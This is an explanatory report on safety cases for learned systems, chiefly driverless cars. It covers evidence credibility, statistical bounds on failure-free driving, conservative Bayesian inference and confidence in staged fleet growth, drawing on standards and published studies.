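# Credibility of Safety Evidence for Learned Systems: How Trust in a Safety Case Is Established over Time and Scale

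## What a safety case is and what makes its evidence credible

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military equipment for decades, and companies that build driverless cars now write them too. The general term for this kind of argument, whether it is about safety or another property such as security, is "assurance case".

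In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace the idea of a safety case to the 1970s, when safety engineers began to require an explanation of how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s, engineers structured that explanation as a tree of claims that rests on evidence.

In June 2026 a forum hosted by the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require a system to drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group had explained in March that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (session reports accompanying UNECE, *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*,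 2026). The version for parties to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement is still pending and will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object, according to the notice they received in July (United Nations, 2026).

Rules of this kind shift work onto whoever reads the case. An inspector has to decide whether the evidence is credible and how much of the claim it supports, whereas a fixed test would only require checking the result.

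### Claims, arguments and evidence

The British military standard, quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, uses nearly the same wording. ISO 26262, the car industry's older standard for electrical and electronic faults, is narrower. As quoted in *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (Cieslik, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues, 2023), it requires the argument to show that the safety requirements are complete and that the evidence satisfies them. This assumes that somebody can write a complete list of requirements, which is a large assumption for a driverless car.

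Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in city C and claims that release R of its car will cause fewer injury crashes per million miles there than human drivers do. A release is one fixed version of the software and hardware that the company approves for deployment as a unit. If the company retrains the software, the result is a different release, and strictly speaking the claim about R does not cover it.

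The claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Evidence is a record of an observation or experiment, such as a log of simulated near-collisions, a count of real crashes or an auditor's report. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, usually by breaking the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support more directly: that R rarely starts a dangerous situation, that R responds well when another driver starts one, that R stops safely when a sensor fails, and that the company counted human crashes in city C the same way it counted its own.

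The four smaller claims establish the main one only if the list is complete, and it isn't. A passenger who opens a door into the path of a cyclist causes an injury that fits none of the four. Bloomfield and Rushby call the missing assertion that the list is complete a side condition, and they want whoever writes the case to state it and support it with its own evidence. If the side condition is well supported, the smaller claims guarantee the main claim, and the step is deductive. Without it, they only suggest that the main claim is true, and the step is inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby accept inductive steps in an unfinished case but want them eventually removed, because doubts "have nowhere to hide" in a deductive argument.

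"City C" is shorthand for the particular streets, speeds, weather and hours for which the company has designed R. Together these conditions form R's operating domain, which the industry calls an "operational design domain". The comparison has to use the same domain for R and for human drivers. If R doesn't drive in snow, the comparison should exclude human drivers' crashes in snow.

"Safe" needs a definition too, since no car carries zero risk. The standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. They differ on what makes a risk unreasonable. ISO 26262 calls a risk unreasonable if people judge it unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves the level open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets a level by calling a risk unreasonable if it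 exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operating domain. An amendment by the European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), did not change this definition. EU law thus makes human driving the benchmark, much as the example does, and replaces a moral judgment with a comparison that could, at least in principle, be made using crash counts.

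Residual risk is the risk that remains after all the safety measures. To decide whether it is low enough, a company sets acceptance criteria, which are stated tests or thresholds that a release must meet before deployment. For example, the company might require R's predicted rate of injury crashes to be at least a fifth below the human rate. Cieslik and colleagues report growing interest in criteria of this sort, known as "positive risk balance", which means that the automated system does statistically better than human drivers.

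R could halve the total number of injury crashes and still hit more cyclists than human drivers do, and an average of this kind would not show it. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) therefore recommend criteria for behaviour in single events as well as for overall rates. They work at Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, and describe their own company's approach.

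### Why learned systems make the claim hard to support

A learned system gets most of its behaviour from training on data and comparatively little from hand-written rules. The engineers of a conventional brake controller can write down what it should do for each combination of inputs, and testers can then work through the specification. Nobody can write such a specification for the streets of city C. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers cannot fully specify an open environment at design time, which leaves gaps in their knowledge that make the requirements, and therefore the testing, incomplete. Careful development reduces the resulting risk but never removes it.

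A hand-written driving program would face the same open street, but learning makes the problem worse. If engineers write a rule for giving way to ambulances, a reviewer can read the rule and look for its exceptions. In a trained network, the same behaviour depends on many numerical parameters and on the ambulances in the training data, so there may be no code that a reviewer could inspect in place of a test.

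Retraining a learned system can change behaviours that nobody meant to change, because it adjusts parameters that many behaviours share. In a conventional program, an engineer who changes one module can often argue that the others behave as before. Suppose the company retrains the previous release, Q, on thousands of scenes from construction zones and calls the result R. R may well handle construction zones better, but it may also have become slightly worse at recognising cyclists at dusk, which nobody has a particular reason to check. Evidence about Q therefore does not automatically apply to R, yet when the company must decide about R, most of its real driving record comes from Q and earlier releases.

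The city also changes after the tests. Electric scooters may arrive, a bridge closure may send traffic through a school district, and local drivers may learn that the taxis always yield and start cutting in front of them. The company may add cars and extend their hours. Loba and colleagues therefore want the argument to address whether its assumptions remain valid during operation, as well as how the company first reached an acceptable risk. The benchmark can also change, since human drivers may crash less (or more) in three years than they do now.

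### Product and process, prediction and observation

Evidence about R comes in two broad kinds. Product evidence concerns how the system behaves in tests or in operation. Process evidence concerns how the company built, checked and managed the system, such as whether engineers reviewed changes, how the company tracks known faults, and whether staff can halt a launch. Loba and colleagues quote guidance in ISO 26262 that makes the same distinction, between arguments from "features of the implemented item" and arguments from features of the development and assessment process.

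Process evidence is indirect, because a team's discipline does not fully determine how safe its car is or how many crashes it has in a given year. Assessors still want it, partly because the most serious crashes are so rare that tests may never produce one, and partly because product evidence depends on it. For example, a simulation result supports the claim about R only if the software tested in the simulator was R. Assessors have to check this in the records, because running more simulations would not show which software was tested.

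When evidence is collected matters as much as what kind it is. Before the company deploys R, it can only predict R's performance in service, using simulation, track tests, supervised driving and the records of earlier releases. After deployment, it can count the miles R drove and the people who got hurt. Favarò and colleagues treat approval as a prediction in this sense, and they distinguish the credibility of predicted data from that of data observed in fully autonomous operation. Observation is more direct, but it is slow. By their account, high confidence in "lagging" indicators such as collision counts takes years. "Leading" indicators, such as how closely a car passes other road users, are available sooner, but someone has to show that they correlate with injuries.

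The delay is a bigger problem for a system that changes often. If the company replaces R after two months, R's crash record may never grow large enough to confirm the prediction about it. The company will instead have a record that spans many releases, and using that record for the newest release requires an argument that the releases are sufficiently alike.

### What "credible" has meant

The word "credibility" has a different history in each field that contributes to a safety case. In engineering standards, evidence is credible when it holds up under examination by someone who did not produce it. Favarò and colleagues cite guidelines from MISRA, a British motor-industry body, that connect credibility with an independent assessor's ability to judge whether the argument and evidence are true and valid. UL 4600 uses the term in a similar way.

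People who build simulations use "credibility" to mean something closer to a tool's fitness for use. Under the European Commission's regulation, an assessor should examine five properties of a simulation: capability (what it can do and what risks come with it), accuracy (how well it reproduces the target data), correctness (how sound its data and algorithms are), usability (what training and experience its users need) and fitness for purpose (how well it suits the operating domain and the assessment at hand). The assessment ends by defining an "envelope" within which the tool can support approval. A simulator may therefore be credible for emergency braking on a dry motorway but not for pedestrians in heavy rain.

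Insurers use "credibility" to mean confidence in a forecast. They set premiums by predicting future losses from past ones, which may be few or come from somewhat different customers. According to Favarò and colleagues' summary, credibility depends on how applicable, believable and trustworthy the underlying data are for that estimate. Actuaries have a formula for how much weight to give an insurer's own small record relative to a larger record from others.

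In all three usages, credibility belongs to evidence for a particular claim. The same crash log can be excellent evidence about Q in dry weather and poor evidence about R in snow. Credibility is therefore best understood as the degree to which evidence deserves to be believed and to count for the claim it supports. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues knew of no agreed way to establish credibility for a whole safety case, and Waymo devised its own method.

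### What to ask of a piece of evidence

Five questions cover most of what can go wrong:

- Is it accurate?
- Does it concern this release and this place?
- Is there enough of it?
- Would it have looked different had the system been unsafe?
- Who checked it?

Accuracy is the most familiar requirement for credible evidence. A crash database may omit injuries that nobody reported to the police, and a simulation may give the tyres too much grip. Even accurate evidence may describe a different system or setting from the one the safety case covers, such as another software release or a city with wider streets and less rain.

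Whether the evidence is sufficient depends partly on quantity, since injury crashes are rare and a short record contains few or none. It also depends on coverage, meaning how much of the range of relevant situations the evidence represents. Ten million miles on the same suburban loop provide little coverage. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the British military standard, describes sufficiency as one of the most subtle questions in constructing a safety argument.

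People probably neglect the fourth question most, and it is the one that Bloomfield and Rushby press hardest. Evidence that fits a claim is weak if it fits the opposite of the claim equally well. Write *c* for the claim that R is safer than human drivers in city C, and *e* for the evidence that R passed a certain set of tests. The comparison that matters is between P(e | c), the probability that R would pass if the claim were true, and P(e | not c), the probability that R would pass if it were false. The statistician I. J. Good, who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, measured the weight of evidence by the logarithm of the ratio of the two. Another measure, from Kemeny and Oppenheim, divides their difference by their sum:

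[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

It is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence that counts against the claim.

Suppose, for illustration, that a safe release would pass the tests 95% of the time. If an unsafe release would pass 90% of the time, the measure is about 0.03, and an assessor who was 50% confident in the claim should move only to about 51%. If an unsafe release would pass just 10% of the time, the measure is about 0.81, and the assessor should move to about 90%. The company would report the same result in both cases, that R passed.

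Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, the means by which testers decide whether a test's outcome was correct. The developers have validated the oracle extensively against the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little. The old validation gives no information about the changed requirements, because a sound oracle and an unsound one could both have done well before the change. Unless the developers know more about the oracle and how the requirements divide up, Bloomfield and Rushby put the measure at zero. They do not generally recommend attaching numbers to such judgments, and think that "low", "medium" and "high" will usually do. Most of the benefit comes from having to imagine the unsafe system and ask what its test report would have looked like.

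The company that wants to deploy R is badly placed to do that imagining because it is also building a case in R's favour. Bloomfield and Rushby regard confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, as a natural hazard of the method. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the related worry that a safety case will contain only favourable evidence. Outside reviewers are a good defence, but Bloomfield and Rushby observe that they are typically involved only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Under EU law, the approval authority must examine the documents that support a simulation's credibility and carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, and it may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone. Even so, the manufacturer runs the simulations and writes the documents, so a reviewer who sees only the submitted file will have trouble noticing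 a test that the company ran but left out.

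## How much operation without failure can prove

A company can omit a failed simulation from its safety evidence more easily than a fatal crash on a public road. A long record of driving without serious harm is therefore attractive evidence for release R, and nobody needs to understand how the software works to use it. The strength of this evidence depends on the length of the record and on how rare the harm is meant to be. For the worst harms, the record usually needs to be longer than a company can collect.

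### The classical bound

Let p be the probability that R fails in one trial. A trial can be a mile, an hour or a flight, and a failure can be any event the assessor cares about, such as a death. If p is the same in every trial and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of failure in another, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n.

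Suppose the company claims that p is below some bound b. If the claim is false, p is at least b, and the chance of a clean record is at most (1 − b)^n. The assessor chooses n large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

(1 − b)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − b) ≈ 3/b

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − b) is nearly −b when b is small. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the company needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

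If one failure occurs, the assessor has to work out the probability that an unsafe release would fail *at most* once. For small b, this is about e^(−nb) × (1 + nb), where e is the base of natural logarithms, and it falls to 5% when nb is about 4.7. The company then needs 4.7/b trials, over 50% more than the 3/b needed with no failures. It should also set its stopping rule in advance. If it plans to stop at 3/b trials after no failures but continue to 4.7/b after one, an unsafe release has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

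"95% confidence" here means that an unsafe release would have had a 5% chance of producing such a good record, which is the P(e | not c) of the previous section. People often mistake it for a 95% probability that the claim is true. An assessor who gave the claim a 10% chance beforehand would reach only about 69% after the clean record, even if a safe release were certain to produce one.

### Software that must almost never fail

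Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before anyone tried to certify a driverless car. Critical systems in civil airliners must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. By the classical bound, demonstrating that rate would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single computer.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) worked through a similar requirement at NASA, which allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one copy would take more than a million years on average to produce one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

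One popular way around the problem, which did not help, is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the falling failure rate with a statistical model called a reliability growth model. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to an experiment in which the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued perfectly, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear.

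The other is redundancy, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the system acts on the majority's output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion. But an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions and a million inputs, produced many more joint failures than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one version fails, another is more likely to fail too. Testing can't confirm independence at such low failure rates. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures even if the true rate were about a thousand times what independence implied.

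Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor holds degrees of belief about the unknown failure rate and revises them as data arrive. For an assessor who starts with no opinion about the rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time t after running for time T without failure is

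T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, an assessor with no other knowledge should give even odds to another 1,000 failure-free hours and only about a 9% chance to another 10,000. To give even odds to a billion more, the assessor would first have to observe a billion hours without failure.

Later writers often cited this work as setting a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, replied that they had set no fixed limit, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. By then, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. In their view, this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment and the check on each result could be trusted.

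### How many miles for a car

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, applied the classical bound to driverless cars. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a test fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. In the study's example, 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A larger fleet would finish sooner but would still have to drive 275 million miles.

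They also asked two harder questions, since real cars will have crashes:

| What the miles should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate better than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

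All the figures are for 95% confidence, and the last row is also for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The second row requires far more miles than the first because it depends on counting deaths. An estimate good to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Smaller improvements take even more miles to detect, and Kalra and Paddock calculated 215 billion for a car only 5% better than human drivers.

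How much a driving record can prove also depends on the severity of the crashes in question. The company's claim about R in city C concerned injury crashes, and a record in the low hundreds of millions of miles could support such a claim. The same record would settle very little about deaths.

Even these mileages are somewhat low, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known. The fatality rate changes over time, and in 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Perhaps 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes also go unreported, by one estimate they cite.

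### Adding what the assessor already believes

The classical bound doesn't use anything the company knew before the first mile, such as its simulation results or the design of its emergency braking. A Bayesian assessor can include that knowledge, but the standard method needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one. People tend to pick a mathematically convenient prior, and when the data contain no failures, the answer may depend heavily on that choice.

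Conservative Bayesian inference requires less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extended it to driverless cars and to records that contain failures.

The assessor first states one belief they can defend: with confidence a, the failure rate is no higher than an engineering target e. (From here on, e is a rate, not a piece of evidence.) The target is stricter than b, the bound the company wants to claim. The assessor doesn't specify how the probability a is spread below e, or where the remaining 1 − a lies above it.

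Infinitely many complete priors fit that one belief. The method looks for the one that leaves the *least* confidence in the claim after n clean trials. It places all of a exactly at e, because among the acceptable rates e is the least likely to produce a clean record. It places all of 1 − a a hair above b, because among the rates that make the claim false this one is the most likely to produce a clean record. It puts nothing between e and b, since any probability there would count in the company's favour. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence that the assessor's belief allows:

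a(1 − e)^n / [a(1 − e)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

Every other prior that respects the stated belief gives at least this much.

Zhao and colleagues took b to be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and e to be a hundred times lower, at 1.09 per 10 billion. They set a at 0.9. The odds in favour of the claim begin at 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. Each death-free mile multiplies the odds by (1 − e)/(1 − b), so

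n ≈ ln(19/9) / (b − e) ≈ 0.747 / (1.08 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 69 million miles

This is a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, because the prior replaces the other 206 million. With a = 0.5, the same formula requires 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure. With a = 0.8 it requires 144 million, and with a = 0.95 it requires none, because an assessor who is already 95% sure that the car beats the stricter target is at least that sure that it meets the looser bound. A doubtful assessor with a = 0.1 needs 476 million miles, well above the classical figure.

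The method also limits how much confidence failure-free driving can provide. If the company wants to claim only that R meets the target, b equals e in the formula, the powers cancel, and a is left. The assessor's guaranteed confidence in that claim is therefore still 90% even after a trillion clean miles, because the remaining 10% of belief might lie on rates just above e, which no driving record could distinguish from e itself. For any claim stricter than the target, the guaranteed confidence is zero, since all the assessor's favourable belief might lie at e, which is too high to satisfy the claim. Anyone who wants to claim more needs a further belief about lower rates, supported by its own evidence.

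The method is more practical where requirements are looser. Zhao and colleagues mention farm and industrial vehicles in restricted areas. Suppose the target is one failure per 10,000 miles, and there is 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets it. Fewer than 1,000 miles without failure are then enough to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical bound.

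An assessor can also misuse the method by taking the worst-case prior for one quantity and using it to calculate another. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound differs from the one that gives the highest *expected* failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that using either in place of the other produces results that are too optimistic.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

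Because *a* can replace hundreds of millions of miles of driving, the evidence for it must be as strong as the evidence those miles would provide. The assessor must also choose its value without using the road record, or the same miles will count twice.

Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with similar systems that passed similar checks, and asking what fraction of them turned out to be as good as hoped. Littlewood and Strigini examined this argument in 1993 and found it weak. If a development method has succeeded in all of k earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is (k + 1)/(k + 2). To reach 0.9, the company would need eight earlier systems, all successful. A system succeeds if it meets the target e, and by the classical bound, establishing that for even one system would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death.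 The new system would also have to resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

A more promising source is a simple safety subsystem that doesn't learn, for instance one that monitors the car and brings it to a stop when something goes wrong. Engineers can check such a subsystem by conventional means. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed treating the result of such checking as a probability f that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. If q is the chance of failure per use when there is a fault, the probability of surviving n uses is

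f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't shrink as n grows, so high confidence in perfection can support predictions over a very long period, which a low failure rate cannot. To estimate f, they suggested asking certifiers how many of 100 approved systems would ever fail because of a given kind of flaw, or counting past systems that never did. They acknowledged weaknesses in both approaches. Freedom from faults is a sensible hope for a stop-the-car routine, but it's hard to see what it would mean for a large trained network.

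In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) criticised earlier Bayesian work, including some by members of their own team, for not explaining where the prior knowledge came from. They estimated how often each kind of input would occur in use, measured how reliably the network classified small variations of those inputs, and combined the two into a probability of misclassification. This at least bases the prior on measurements, but it covers only the network. A safety case would still need an argument linking misclassified images to deaths per mile.

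None of this strongly supports a figure like 0.9, so it is sensible to report how the answer changes across the range of values a critic could reasonably defend. If a case holds at 0.9 but fails at 0.8, it depends more on the prior than on the driving record.

### What one failure does

A death changes the worst case. With a clean record, the most sceptical assessor places the favourable belief at e, the highest death rate the target allows, because that is where the record supports an acceptable car least. A death is more surprising the better the car is, so the assessor now moves that belief down to the lowest rate that anyone thinks possible, which Zhao and colleagues put at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A car that good would practically never kill anyone, so a single death makes it very hard to believe that this is such a car.

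In Zhao and colleagues' main example, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The classical figure for one death is about 435 million. Much of the increase comes from the assumed lowest rate. If that rate is one in 10¹¹ instead, the requirement drops to about 710 million miles. Few assessors could say which of the two rates is right, and Zhao and colleagues introduced the lowest rate mainly to reflect hardware failures, such as a burst tyre, that no software can prevent.

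In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that the level of detail in the failure record can matter even more. They consider a safety monitor, a program that checks each manoeuvre the car's main software proposes and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening unnecessarily (a false positive) or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre (a false negative). Its failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of these two failures, and the assessor wants confidence that this rate is below b.

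As before, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor meets a strict target. The assessor also believes that no monitor is perfect, and can express this as a minimum for the combined failure rate or, more demandingly, as a separate minimum for each type of failure. The log may or may not record which type occurred. There is a theorem for each of the four resulting cases, and all four use the same method of finding the acceptable monitor for which the observed record is least likely and the unacceptable one for which it is most likely, then dividing the prior belief between them.

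While the record is clean, the four answers are identical. After one failure they come apart:

| | Minimum for the combined rate only | Separate minimum for each type |
|---|---|---|
| Type of failure not recorded | Confidence recovers with more clean operation (Theorem 1) | Confidence recovers at a similar pace (Theorem 2) |
| Type of failure recorded | Confidence falls to zero and never recovers (Theorem 3) | Confidence recovers, but sometimes needs about 1,000 times more operation (Theorem 4) |

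Confidence can fall to zero when the log records a false negative. If the assessor has only a minimum for the combined rate, an acceptable monitor's rare failures could all be false positives. A false negative rules out such a monitor. If all of the assessor's favourable belief was on that monitor, confidence falls to zero and no later success can restore it. When the log records only "a failure", the same monitor remains a possible explanation, because the failure might have been a false positive.

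Setting a separate minimum rate for each failure type rules out the impossible case but still allows a nearly impossible one. In the published example, the minimum for each type is one in 10¹⁵ classifications. After about 900 billion clean classifications and one failure of known type, the monitor needs roughly ten trillion more classifications to restore 95% confidence. If the type is not recorded, it needs only about ten billion more.

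So an assessor with a less detailed log can be more confident than one with a detailed log, even though both assumed the worst case. The result is guaranteed to be conservative only for the record the assessor analyses, not relative to what the same assessor would have concluded from details that nobody recorded. Salako and Muhammad suggest calculating the confidence for every combination of failure types that could lie behind the log and keeping the lowest. For two unlabelled failures, this means three calculations: two false positives, two false negatives, and one of each. The result from the less detailed log is in effect an average over these cases, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

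The assessor needs evidence to rule out a monitor that is incapable of false negatives, even if nobody really believes in one. Oddly, this means that proof that the monitor produces some false negatives and some false positives protects confidence in the system. Salako and Muhammad point to studies in which even the best pedestrian detectors kept making errors. Setting a minimum error probability, even one as low as one in 10¹⁵, is still a judgment, and how much confidence falls after a failure depends on it.

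Good labels also take a lot of work to produce. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually in a simulation, and the analysis assumes that these reconstructions are correct. The analysis also counts classifications rather than miles, and Salako and Muhammad do not show how to convert monitor failures into crashes.

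### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume independent trials, stable conditions and unchanged software. Real driving breaks each assumption to some degree.

Trials are not independent when conditions persist. A week of dry, quiet roads gives thousands of easy miles in a row, and a poor system can get through them as well as a good one. Salako and Muhammad repeated their analysis for an assessor who has some doubt about independence. As results without failure accumulated, the guaranteed confidence first rose and then fell towards zero, because a very long run without failure began to look like a long easy stretch. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that confidence can instead grow towards certainty when the record includes some failures, though a run of consecutive failures requires much more testing. Presumably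 scattered failures help because they show that the record was not one long easy stretch. An assessor should ask how the miles are spread over routes, seasons and times of day before counting them.

Conditions are stable if the trials represent future use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one site to the other. Conservative methods now allow partial credit for evidence from earlier conditions. In one worked example, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) found that 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old conditions counted for only about 120 in the new ones. If the failure rate drifts during the test itself, a single p no longer describes the system, and Butler and Finelli point out that testers would need even more data to track the changing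 rate.

The assumption that the software does not change is the hardest one to keep for a learned system. Strictly, each new release starts with no record of failure-free operation. Repairing the software after a failure also changes it, and Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program.

A falling rate of "disengagements", in which test drivers take over from the software, doesn't show that the latest update was an improvement. Developers are tempted to rely on the trend across releases because disengagements are much more common than crashes and their rate tends to fall over time. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement reports. The forecasts are useful for planning tests, but the later paper argues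 against basing safety decisions on them. Nervous drivers take over needlessly, dangerous moments go unrecorded when luck prevents a crash, and drivers may pay less attention as the software improves. Above all, a model fitted to past releases can't reflect a bad update until failures occur.

If a simple safety subsystem catches most dangerous errors, the overall failure rate may stay roughly constant while the learned part changes. Zhao and colleagues offer this as a reason to accept the constant-rate model as a first approximation. The model is still only approximate, because retraining also changes which errors the subsystem has to catch.

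If the company replaces release R after two months, Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars will have driven about 3.7 million miles with it. That is almost enough for the injury bound, provided nobody has been hurt, but only a little over 1% of the miles required for the death bound.

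## How confidence carries over between releases, places and fleet sizes

When the company decides whether to launch release R in city C, most of its driving record comes from release Q and earlier releases, perhaps in another city and with fewer cars. The company can't practically start again from zero after every change, but counting every old mile in full would mean assuming that nothing important had changed.

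Engineers can respond by claiming less at first, putting a few cars on the road for a short time and expanding only if nothing goes wrong. They can also try to work out how much evidence the old record still provides. Most companies do some of both, usually without doing the calculations.

### Confidence for the next few months

In 2014, Rushby and colleagues used the idea of starting small to explain how regulators can reasonably certify an airliner. An aircraft type may make 100 million to a billion flights in its lifetime, but it makes only about a thousand test flights before certification. A thousand clean flights can support a prediction about only the first six months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Rushby and colleagues described a way to "bootstrap" forward from there. If those months pass without a catastrophic failure, the longer record supports a prediction about the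 next six months with a larger fleet.

The calculation behind it comes from Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. As in the previous section, f is the probability that the software contains no dangerous fault, and q is its chance of failure per use if it does contain one. After n uses without failure, the probability of surviving m more is

[f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^(n+m)] / [f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n]

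The assessor doesn't have to know q, and can instead use the value that makes this probability lowest. That value lies between the extremes, because software with a very high q would almost certainly have failed already, and software with a very low q would probably survive the next period too.

Suppose an assessor starts with a probability f of 0.5 that the system is not faulty, and a fleet then drives for a year without a serious crash. The guarantee is lowest if a faulty system has about a 41% chance of getting through a year. In that case, the probability of one clean year was 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.41, or about 0.71, and the probability of two was about 0.59. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.83, the guaranteed probability of another clean year with the same number of cars. For a period many times longer than the record, the guarantee falls back towards the initial 0.5.

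### How fast a fleet can grow

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, turned this calculation into a method for planning a fleet's growth. They use "mishap" for whatever event the assessor wants to avoid, such as a fatal accident caused by the self-driving software. The guaranteed confidence depends only on f and on how long the next period is compared with all the operation so far. The table gives the f an assessor needs:

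| Next period compared with all operation so far | f for 90% confidence of no mishap | f for 95% | f for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Equally long | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 times as long | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 times as long | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 times as long | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the bottom row, practically all the confidence was there before anyone drove. In the top row, driving supplies a large part of it.

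A car that relies on a large trained network can't plausibly be free of faults, so Bishop and colleagues use an approximation for its early test period. Their assessor is 80% confident that the car has at most one such accident per 100 million kilometres, which is near the human average for fatal ones. Each test car drives 10,000 kilometres a month. Over the first 100 car-months, a car that meets the bound has at most a 1% chance of an accident, so the assessor can treat f as 0.8 with little error. If the company wants 90% confidence at each stage, the table allows it to drive three times as much as it has already driven:

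| Stage | Cars | Car-months already driven | Car-months in this stage | Guaranteed confidence of no mishap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Month 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 90% |
| Month 3 | 9 | 4 | 9 | 91% |
| Next 4.3 months | 9 | 13 | 39 | 90% |

The guarantee is weakest in the first month. With no earlier operation as evidence, confidence is just the prior 80%, and the permitted risk is twice what the company said it would accept. In the worst case at that stage, the car is almost certain to crash within a month. Track tests and driving with a safety driver could make such a car very implausible, but that evidence has to come from outside the schedule.

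At the start, the chance of an accident somewhere in the schedule could also be as high as about 20%, and adding stages doesn't lower that limit. The stages help because a bad release will probably have its first accident while only a few cars are running it, so the company can stop before the others are on the road.

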